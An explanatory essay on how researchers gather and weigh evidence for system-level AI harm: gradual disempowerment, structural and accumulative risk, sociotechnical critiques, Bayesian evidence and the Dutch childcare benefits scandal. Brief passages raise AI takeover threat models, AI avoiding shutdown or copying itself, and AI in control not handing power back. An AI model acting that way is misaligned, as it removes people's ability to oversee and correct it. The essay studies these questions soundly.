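# Evidence for system-level AI harm: field studies, models and scenarios

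## What system-level AI harm is, and why its evidence is disputed

System-level AI harm arises from interactions among many AI systems, organisations and people, and cannot be explained by a fault in any single system. Researchers disagree about how much of it exists, how much is coming, and what would count as evidence for it. Some study AI already in use, through interviews, records and tests. Others use economic models, simulations and written scenarios to reason about harms that have not yet happened.

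The evidence can differ greatly from one case to the next. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reported that the office stopped their payments and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistake. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (NL Times, 2024) traced the false accusations to an algorithm that the tax office used to detect fraud. By then the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts and arrears, most of it connected with the scandal. The number of victims is uncertain. In June 2026 NL Times (2026) reported, citing sources, that some 20,000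 parents had received compensation wrongly. Officials had assumed that their own records of letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said that no letter had reached them. Researchers can still examine the letters and debts and study the families involved.

A country's politicians could come to rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, then to draft those laws, and then to tell them what existing law says. Elections would continue and public services might well improve, but citizens would have less and less effect on what the state does, without receiving any notice of the change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future of this kind. There are no victims to interview yet, and there is no agreed way to measure whether such a future is approaching.

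### Harm, structure and accumulation

Safety engineers are familiar with the idea that a harm can belong to a whole system rather than to one part of it. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues call such harm emergent because it results from technical, social and institutional components and how they interact. One of their examples is a job recommendation system that has learned from biased hiring records and so shows some applicants fewer relevant openings. Those applicants ask caseworkers for an explanation or look for legal grounds to complain. Hiring staff have to use an opaque tool that they feel unprepared to contest. Complaints take up time, and employers reach fewer qualified people, which defeats the purpose of the system. Repairing the model would address the bias but would not provide the explanation, a complaints channel or the legal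 grounds.

The Dutch case fits this definition at least in part. An algorithm can flag a family, but the demand for full repayment after a small mistake comes from an enforcement rule.

Structural risk is the possibility of harm, whereas system-level harm is the damage itself. The risk arises when AI changes the incentives and environment in which people and organisations act, without any accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed this perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts habitually classed every AI risk as either accident or misuse. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but on one prominent (and still debated) reading,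 interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring about a war that few had set out to start.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, even a defensively minded government might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. Changing one decision-maker's behaviour would leave the risk roughly the same. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it is better to study the steepness of the slope than whatever set the snow moving.

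They also look at how existing structures affect AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. This accident had structural causes, which shows why the boundary of the category is hard to draw. A later commentary, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that if structural risk means any risk in which structural causes are especially important, its boundary will be vague.

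The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh extends this idea to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Most writing on the subject assumes what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the decisive hypothesis, which holds that catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. She contrasts this with the accumulative hypothesis, which holds that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

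Kasirzadeh divides the path into stages taken from systems analysis. A disturbance starts somewhere, spreads through the connections between the economy, politics and the military, grows through feedback, and at some threshold pushes the whole system into a different state. The disturbances are ones that AI ethics already studies: manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, job loss and the erosion of rights. She therefore thinks that research on social harms and research on existential risk have a common subject. She supports the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040 and leaves it to others to determine where the thresholds lie.

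### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues are similarly skeptical of sudden catastrophes, but their scenario can end without a collapse, in an economy that is growing fast but no longer serves people.

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for the degree to which any system, whether an economy or a chatbot, satisfies what humans want. By that measure today's large institutions are fairly well aligned, though not inherently. People steer them explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, because the institutions cannot run without human work and thought. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to keep them educated and tolerably content, and the clerks and soldiers can refuse orders. Firms need customers, who have money mainly because other firms need workers. Culture has also depended on people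 to carry it, so beliefs that ruined the community holding them tended to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit steering matters more than it appears to, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent.

AI may remove this dependence by becoming a better substitute for human cognition across nearly all tasks, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. Competition then pushes firms and states to rely less on people. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers loses ground to its rivals. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power, even if each system does exactly what its operator asked.

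Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that institutions will continue to check one another, as they do when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. One institution can influence another for the worse as readily as for the better. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and culture. Solving a problem in one area can also create a problem in another. Suppose AI takes most paid work and the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI profits. People would have incomes, but the government would no longer need their taxes, while they would need its payments. Citizens would lose an old source of democratic leverage, and the state would gain leverage over them. Finally, the incentive to replace people is present in the economy, culture and the state at once, so there is no obvious place from which to push back.

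Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives it. They are concerned with disempowerment across society, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for situational disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models.

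The parts of this argument rest on different kinds of evidence. Data support its description of the present economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. These figures show how much the economy now depends on people. A fall in them would be notable, but they do not show one. The evidence on culture is an anecdote about the erratic "Sydney" personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users spread its conversations online, these entered later training data, and people found that they could get similar behaviour from unrelated models. Kulveit and colleagues offer this as an early case of machines helping to reproduce a cultural pattern, and they grant that it did little actual harm.

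The section on the state relies largely on analogy. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government living on AI profits might become less responsive for the same reason. Historical work linking taxation, military service and mass education to political rights supports the same inference. The comparison for relative disempowerment in culture is with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

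The rest is reasoning about incentives, including the central steps that competition will push people out of most roles, that their influence will shrink as a result, and that losses in one domain will deepen losses in the others. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning would be hard to check. They call for measures of human influence, and admit that for many of the systems in question they have no external reference point for judging alignment.

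### The sociotechnical tradition

Sociotechnical research studies a technology together with the people, institutions and practices around it. Its best-known disagreement with computer science is over abstraction, the practice of describing a system only by its inputs and outputs. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticises researchers who tried to build fair machine-learning models this way. It argues that fairness is a property of a court or an employer, and that looking for it in the software is a category mistake, which it calls an abstraction error.

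Selbst and colleagues' running example is the score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will fail to appear. A developer may guarantee that the score, used with certain thresholds, keeps racial disparity below some figure. But judges decide whom to release, and they follow such recommendations inconsistently. If a judge overrides the score more often for one group than another, the guarantee may not limit racial disparity in the judge's decisions. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, a failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

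They describe four more traps. The portability trap is carrying a tool into a setting with different local concerns. The formalism trap is substituting a formula for a contested idea. Journalists at ProPublica faulted a risk score called COMPAS because its error rates differed between racial groups, and its maker replied that its accuracy was equal across them. Mathematics alone cannot decide which measure defines fairness. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people who use it. A judge who sees a dangerousness score at every sentencing may come to give dangerousness more weight than rehabilitation or the other purposes of punishment. The solutionism trap is never asking whether the court needed a tool at all.

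Later work in the tradition accepts that every study has to leave things out. De Troya and colleagues argue that large organisations cannot function without abstraction, since a caseworker and a data scientist must cooperate without knowing everything the other knows. Abstraction becomes an error when it omits something that mattered. They add that deciding what matters is partly a political choice, which is a reason to ask who made it.

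Alondra Nelson, a social scientist and former acting director of the White House science office, wants researchers to study AI systems as they are deployed, while choices about design and regulation are still open. In *Field Theory* (2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, she warns that social scientists who wait until the systems are "fully entrenched" will be left to document the consequences. Starting early raises the dilemma of whether to act before harm is proven. Nelson prefers to base the research on ethnography, long engagement with people where they live and work, because AI's effects differ by race, class and geography in ways that aggregate data routinely hide. She would also use machine learning to find patterns in large datasets and have ethnographers or historians interpret them. But she cautions that simulations can make their designers' assumptions look natural, and that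 a model may predict well without explaining anything.

### What each side holds against the other

Part of the dispute is about which research gets attention and status. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety researchers often treat work on bias, privacy, misinformation and private concentrations of power as marginal, and reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Kasirzadeh cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about existential risk and later said that, unlike his own concerns, he did not consider those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru "existentially serious".

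The evidence is disputed for separate reasons. From a sociotechnical perspective, a model or scenario of a whole society leaves out the details that determine who gets hurt. *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly describes "humans" losing influence, where Nelson would ask which humans lose it and who gains. The builder's assumptions may also reappear in the results and be mistaken for findings. Objections also come from outside the sociotechnical side. For example, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in the gradual scenarios.

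Researchers on structural risk, in turn, object that fieldwork and audits record harms that have already occurred, usually at one site or in one system at a time, and that a study that ends at the faulty tool identifies only the last step in the causal chain. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions remain tolerable because they depend on people, and every institution open to study today still does. If they are right, fieldwork has a deeper limit, because an ethnographer in a welfare office would be observing this safeguard while it still worked and could report very little about what happens once it is gone.

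The two camps overlap. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians brought into AI policy because they study how bad outcomes happen without anyone intending them. Both camps also face the same questions of method, which have standard names in social science.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. For example, Selbst and colleagues suggest that a court's record of who failed to appear may largely reflect who is poor.

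A finding has external validity if it holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. For example, a risk score that works well in one court district may work poorly in another.

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the cause under study. Working out how many of the 1,600 Dutch children were removed from their homes because of the benefits scandal would require knowing how many would have been removed without it.

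## Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

Nobody can test the statement that AI will gradually disempower people, because it combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false. Falling wages would support one claim and a government that ignored its voters would support another, but neither would establish all of them. Before gathering evidence, researchers have to separate the claims and write down what would count for and against each.

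### Gradual disempowerment as a chain

One way to break up the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is as five links, each of which assumes the ones before it.

| Link | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human work | Firms cut staff in many occupations at once, and the people they let go find no comparable work | People move into new tasks as AI takes over old ones |
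| Income moves away from labour | Labour share falls for years in the industries that use AI most | Labour share holds steady in those industries |
| States and firms depend less on people | A tax office or a large company runs normally through a long strike | Strikes still stop services, and taxes on wages still fund the state |
| They respond less to people | Governments that live on AI profits stop changing course after elections and protests | Those governments stay as responsive as others |
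| The change becomes hard to reverse | An organisation tries to take a function back from AI and fails | Organisations switch the AI off and carry on |

A reader can accept the early links and reject the later ones. If someone gives each of the five links an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). The probability of disempowerment could be higher, because people could lose influence by other routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sketches a similar path from delegation to lost influence and cautions that other paths may have a different structure.

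Tom Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that income can shift away from labour and still go to humans. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition among systems that are easy to copy may push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. A falling labour share would therefore show that workers were getting a smaller share of income, but not that humans as a whole were. To show a loss for humans as a whole, a researcher would have to find money accumulating where no person could direct its use. But owners keep their income only while a state enforces their property rights, and everyone else would need payments from the state, so Davidson's objection depends heavily on the state still responding to people.

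Dependence is harder to measure than money. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes metrics for the erosion of human decision-making that draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter, and it is minimal if it needs every member to do so. The metrics would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. For example, a committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If AI systems took two of the seats, only one of the ten would consist entirely of people. If they took three, they could outvote the people every time.

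Most real decisions have no such seats to count. An official who signs whatever an AI system drafts is still formally the one who decides, just as Britain collects taxes in the king's name though the king does not set them.

Claims about responsiveness have to specify who is losing influence. Davidson accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, but he expects power to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He does not see why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would lose power too, unless the AI systems were misaligned. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That figure comes from rough notes and is not based on data. Growing political inequality would support the claim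 that most people are losing influence, but it would not show whether everyone will.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if AI served them better than human officials do. On this view, the number of decisions AI makes is a poor measure of the state's responsiveness, and researchers would have to compare what people want with what the state does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that someone would still have to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

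The same work counts disempowerment, the last link, as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of ever getting it back. Heavy dependence on AI does not prove either. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why reversal might fail: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be complex and expensive. Organisations can test some of this now, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend that they assess whether they could restore human decision-making. For example, a tax office might switch off its AI for a week to see whether staff could still process returns. This would reveal a loss of skill, but not whether whoever held power in a real crisis would allow a return to human decision-making.

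Davidson thinks that gradual change is less urgent because people will understand the problem better as it develops and can use powerful AI to respond. He may be right, but only if people notice the problem while they can still act on it.

### Three ways a harm can be invisible

When a search for a harm finds nothing, people who believe in the harm may say it is invisible. They could mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

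The harm may already be happening without anyone measuring it. Boudreaux's example is agenda control, in which AI chooses which options people see but does not vote on the decision. He calls this practically invisible, because people do not know about the options that the system left out. An auditor with access could still find them by comparing the shortlist with the full set of options, and a fieldworker with access could watch how officials use the shortlist. RAND also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks a system covers. A low override rate is ambiguous by itself, since the officials may have stopped checking or the recommendations may be good. Interviews and a sample of independently reviewed cases would help distinguish these explanations.

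Records of chatbot conversations can also expose some, but not all, unmeasured harm. *Who's in Charge?* suggests how the disempowerment of individual users could lead to disempowerment across society. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output fits human values less well, and economically important work would then drift away from those values. Conversation records could show the poor fit, but it would take data on firms and markets to show that such teams were winning.

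A harm may instead be building up below a threshold. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go undetected until people have already ceded authority. It suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects for years, might detect the process earlier. A single visit to a ministry would not detect it. A steady decline in overrides shows the direction of change but not where the threshold lies. To estimate that, researchers need a model of the mechanism or a historical case in which a comparable institution crossed such a line. Moon and Boudreaux provide a fixed reference point by defining a formal end state in which one minimal coalition decides everything, but a real institution's loss of control might become irreversible in practice long before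 it reached that state.

The third possibility is that the harm depends on AI capabilities, or a level of adoption, that nobody has reached yet. In that case, no observation made today can detect it. Researchers have to reason forward with economic models, simulations, written scenarios and historical comparisons, and their conclusions can be no better than their premises. Fieldwork can check some of those premises, such as the premise that clerks restrain a government because they can refuse its orders. If studies of ministries found that refusals rarely changed anything, losing the power to refuse would matter less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

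Anyone who claims that a harm is invisible should say in advance whether they mean it is unmeasured, below the threshold, or still to come. Otherwise they can switch from one explanation to the next as each search finds nothing, and no evidence will ever count against them. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating a clean audit of today's systems as more than weak evidence against a harm that would need far more capable ones.

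### How far an observation should move anyone

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a researcher gives a claim about system-level harm a 10% chance of being true before she sees new evidence. This is her prior, and it equals odds of 1 to 9. She then makes an observation that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by three gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

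The same calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. Suppose there are 100 situations like this one, and the claim is true in 10 of them. The observation appears in 60% of the true cases, which is 6 of the 10, and in 20% of the false ones, which is 18 of the 90. The claim is therefore true in 6 of the 24 situations where the observation appears, which is again 25%. A search that could raise the researcher's confidence must also be able to lower it. If she looks for the observation and does not find it, she is in one of the other 76 situations. The claim is true in only 4 of those, so her estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%.

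If both sides of a dispute predicted an observation with equal confidence, the ratio is one and the 10% stays at 10%, however striking the observation. An example is the dispute between *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI's effects to spread gradually, as those of electricity did. In 2025 the two teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. In their joint Asterisk essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. A perfect score on one of those benchmarks is therefore little reason to prefer either view. The teams called for metrics that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

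Both teams also expected that, until AI could do virtually everything people can, workers who lost one task would probably move to another. The fact that workers find new tasks today is therefore weaker evidence against the first link of the disempowerment chain than it seems. It would be stronger evidence if people kept their jobs in tasks that AI could already do as well and more cheaply.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that after eight weeks, the median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One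 of the best was whether evaluators would find AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong tests.

That last result may not apply to gradual disempowerment. The institute defined catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, which excludes a future in which people are rich but powerless. Economic data bear more directly on that future, but a decade without much change would still give many sceptics little reason to revise their views, since they expect the shift to come centuries from now. When the institute asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

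The final probability depends as much on the prior as on the likelihood ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrated how informative a good question was by describing a sceptic who starts at 1% and would rise to 3.37% if a certain event happened. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, so the event would be slightly stronger evidence than what took the researcher above from 10% to 25%.

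A single prior can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a die with a star on one face and possible stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6, and a single figure would hide that range. CSET recommends mathematical methods that keep the two bounds separate. A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation with several priors. Evidence with a ratio of three moves a prior of 2% to about 6%, and a prior of 30% to about 56%. If a decision would differ between 6% and 56%, the evidence has not settled it.

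### Assumptions that go unstated

Estimating a likelihood ratio requires saying how probable an observation would be if the claim were false, which requires some account of how the harm arises. Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* that people who evaluate the social impacts of generative AI rarely give such an account. They often rely on taxonomies, or lists of categories of harm, which contain their own assumptions. Researchers have written separate taxonomies for language models, image generators and speech generators, which implies that the technology is the main cause of harm and its developer the main actor. Separate taxonomies for schools, courts and hospitals would carry different assumptions.

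Berman and colleagues start from three premises. First, impacts depend on the application and the setting, so a prediction meant to cover every setting is hard to verify. Second, some impacts have no common scale. For example, a developer may want to collect more language data so that a model works equally well in every language, while some Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities put control over their cultural knowledge first, and no score can settle that conflict. Third, choosing what to measure is an exercise of power. They conclude that monitoring and governance, with the affected communities taking part, should come before attempts to predict harm. They offer a short argument with examples rather than a count of evaluations, so "rarely" is their judgement. Monitoring also still requires a model of harm, because whoever monitors has to decide what to watch.

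In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 188 distinct items and kept 81 after screening the abstracts and then reading more closely. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers. Almost none discussed the conditions AI development depends on, such as chips, data, investment and politics.

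From this the reviewers derived questions to put to any such paper:

- Does it rest its view of AI progress on games and benchmarks?
- Does it move from AI to artificial general intelligence without saying how one becomes the other?
- Does it assume that capabilities grow steadily, exponentially or in a way that depends on circumstances?
- Does it consider who owns the systems and infrastructure, and how governments regulate them?
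- Do its authors stand to gain money or influence from attention to the risk?

The reviewers included only papers in English, although they cite an earlier survey which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. They acknowledge that critics also seem to publish outside the two databases. Their search predates *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses institutions at length, so their finding does not automatically apply to it. Bareis and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories, because a forecast that ignores chips and investment may still come true, even though it is poorly supported.

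Their questions are still useful for the disempowerment chain. The chain depends on computing power and electricity becoming cheap enough for AI to undercut most human work. It also depends on an assumption about who will own the AI systems, which is where Davidson's objection starts.

Field researchers should give the same account. Someone who blames an algorithm for what happened to the Dutch families assumes that officials followed its flags, and that without it they would have accused fewer parents or treated them less harshly. If the harsh repayment rule caused most of the harm, the case is weaker evidence about AI.

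## Doing and reading ethnographies and case studies

Ethnography, the method Nelson prefers, relies on long stays with the people under study. A case study explains one event or organisation in detail, using any available evidence, from interviews to court files. Both methods suit the study of system-level harm because the researcher can follow a decision from one office to the next and see where it went wrong.

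### How the work is done

The researcher first needs access to a company or ministry, and whoever grants it usually has an interest in what she will see. She therefore settles the terms beforehand: whom she may talk to, which files she may read, and whether the organisation may change her text. Some researchers avoid the problem by studying themselves. Oduro and Kneese's *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* describes a group at the University of Washington who recorded their own use of generative AI over several months to judge how accessible it was. The group found subtle ableism in some of the results.

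Observation takes months, partly because people behave differently in front of a newcomer and partly because the interesting events are rare. The researcher writes field notes every day and keeps what she saw separate from what she thinks it meant. In interviews she asks about particular occasions, such as the last time an official overrode a score, because people tend to answer general questions with the official policy. She uses documents to establish dates and what people knew at the time, which they may since have forgotten or prefer not to recall.

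To trace a decision, a researcher picks one outcome, such as a stopped payment, and works backwards. She asks who signed it, what was on their screen, which rule or target they were following, who wrote that rule or target, and what happened when someone objected. Disagreements between the interviews, the files and her own notes are usually worth pursuing.

The sociologist Angèle Christin did fieldwork in newsrooms and criminal courts for *Algorithms in Practice* (2017). She found a gap, which she called decoupling, between what algorithmic tools were supposed to do in both places and what they did. Journalists and legal professionals dragged their feet, gamed the tools or criticised them openly, which limited the tools' effect on daily work. An auditor who tested only the software would have overestimated its influence.

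Long fieldwork can also correct a first impression. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley followed 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months. Hamilton reports in *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time* that they found work with AI became more demanding, as people took on a wider range of tasks. A survey in the first few weeks might have recorded only the time saved.

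### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two parliamentary committees reconstructed the Dutch case. The first studied documents, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020, and published its findings a month later in *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020).

Parents could claim childcare allowance from 2005, and the tax office paid it in advance. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause that would let the office depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the office had so many payments to make that it had to work like a machine, and that exceptions would disrupt its work.

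The law did not say what should happen to a parent who made a mistake. In 2009, while investigating suspected fraud at childminding agencies, the tax office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut the allowance to zero for parents who had not paid their own share of the costs. He recommended a lower allowance and an individual assessment, but said a strict reading of the law, which would allow a cut to zero, was arguable. The office chose the strict reading and soon applied it to administrative errors as well. A family could lose the whole year's allowance over a missing signature, even though it had already spent the money on childcare.

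Parents appealed, and from 2011 the Council of State sided with the tax office. Officials at first took the rulings as proof that they were right, and later as proof that they had no choice. The legal scholar Marseille told the committee that the office could have been milder. For a €100 error in a €10,000 allowance, he said, it might have reclaimed €1,000, and he was convinced the courts would have accepted this. Another professor, Zijlstra, thought this less likely.

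Politics made the tax office harsher. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits from fake addresses. The office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. A new anti-fraud team investigated childcare organisations, and the office stopped payments to whole groups of their customers before looking at any parent individually. Senior officials spoke of an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, without figures to support the ratio. In the CAF 11 investigation, the office treated parents this way even though the authorities had concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation.

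Parents who could not repay could ask for a personal payment plan, which took account of their finances and normally ended after two years. The office refused a plan to anyone it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if they failed, the office could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

The algorithm was a self-learning risk model that selected suspect applications for officials to check by hand. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found that using it had made the process discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The office also kept data on second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority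 discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that more than 1.4 million people were still registered with a second nationality in May 2018.

Parents could hardly contest any of this. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked what they had got wrong often received no answer, and that journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about the model.

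The count of victims grew as investigators looked further. The National Ombudsman's report of August 2017 covered 232 families in the CAF 11 investigation. In February 2021, DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people had been labelled as fraudsters. The government had by then told parliament that the tax office had attributed malice or gross negligence to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A random check suggested that 94% of those labels were unjustified by later criteria. The check also counted cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons properly, so the share of people who had done nothing wrong may be lower.

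People inside and outside the government raised the problem many times before ministers accepted it:

| When | Who raised it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | MPs asked the government to reclaim money from fraudulent agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith | A minister replied that under the law the parents had to repay |
| August 2013 | Officials at the social affairs ministry called full repayment a harsh penalty for uninformed parents | The rule stayed |
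| Late 2014 | Tax officials warned of serious financial problems and proposed reclaiming only the unpaid share | Social affairs officials did not favour a change |
| March 2017 | A technical coordinator in the tax office recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents | Managers did not follow the advice, and nobody told the state secretary |
| August 2017 | The Ombudsman published his report | The next state secretary treated the case as an isolated one |
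| By June 2019 | Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and MPs, kept asking questions | The state secretary accepted that the office had treated the CAF 11 parents wrongly |

The parents presumably noticed first, since some had taken their cases to the highest court by 2011. The Ombudsman was the first official body to publish an investigation of the mass stops. More than eight years passed between the MPs' motion and the state secretary's change of mind. The Council of State reversed its case law in October 2019, the all-or-nothing rule ended that December, and the government resigned in January 2021.

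The first committee had less than six months and a remit limited mainly to ministers and top officials. A second committee, with a broader remit, held 40 public hearings in 2023. In its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), it blamed all three branches of government and said that MPs and journalists had driven the tougher fraud policy. It warned that the underlying patterns remained and that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow". Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at those hearings, were still fighting to get their children back when the findings came out, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

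### What one case can prove

A single case can prove that a harm is possible. The Dutch case showed that courts, parliament and an ombudsman can fail to quickly stop a rule that ruins honest families, which a minister might have denied before 2019. It also shows how the harm came about and which safeguards failed. The tax office handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the officials who had made the original decisions. Its legal adviser, who was supposed to supervise how it applied the law, could not advise independently.

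It is harder to show which of the steps mattered. Political scientists use a method called process tracing, in which they work out what each explanation implies about the details of the case and then look for those details. Two tests are especially useful. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that must be present if the explanation is true. Failing the test seriously weakens an explanation, but passing adds little support, because rival explanations may pass too. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be hard to explain in any other way. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it does little to weaken the explanation, since most true explanations leave no such trace.

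Both tests are likelihood ratios in disguise. The probabilities below are invented, and the researcher again starts by giving the explanation a 10% chance.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Estimate if she finds it | Estimate if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 15% | about 1% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | about 63% | about 7% |

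The most popular explanation of the Dutch scandal, that an algorithm ruined the families, fails its hoop test if it means that the risk model was necessary for the harm. If the model had been necessary, parents would not have faced ruinous demands without it. But the tax office adopted the all-or-nothing rule after the 2009 advice, when, by the first committee's account, its computer system was still inadequate and it often checked claims years after paying them. In the group cases, suspicion of a childcare organisation brought parents under scrutiny, with no need for a risk score.

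A weaker version of the claim is that the model made some parents, especially those without Dutch nationality, more likely to come under suspicion. This requires the model to have used nationality or something close to it, and it did. A smoking gun would be a set of case files in which a high score led to a check, the check to a zero allowance, and the zero allowance to a label of malice. The first committee could not have supplied such files, because its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, so the fact that it said relatively little about the model is not evidence that the model was harmless.

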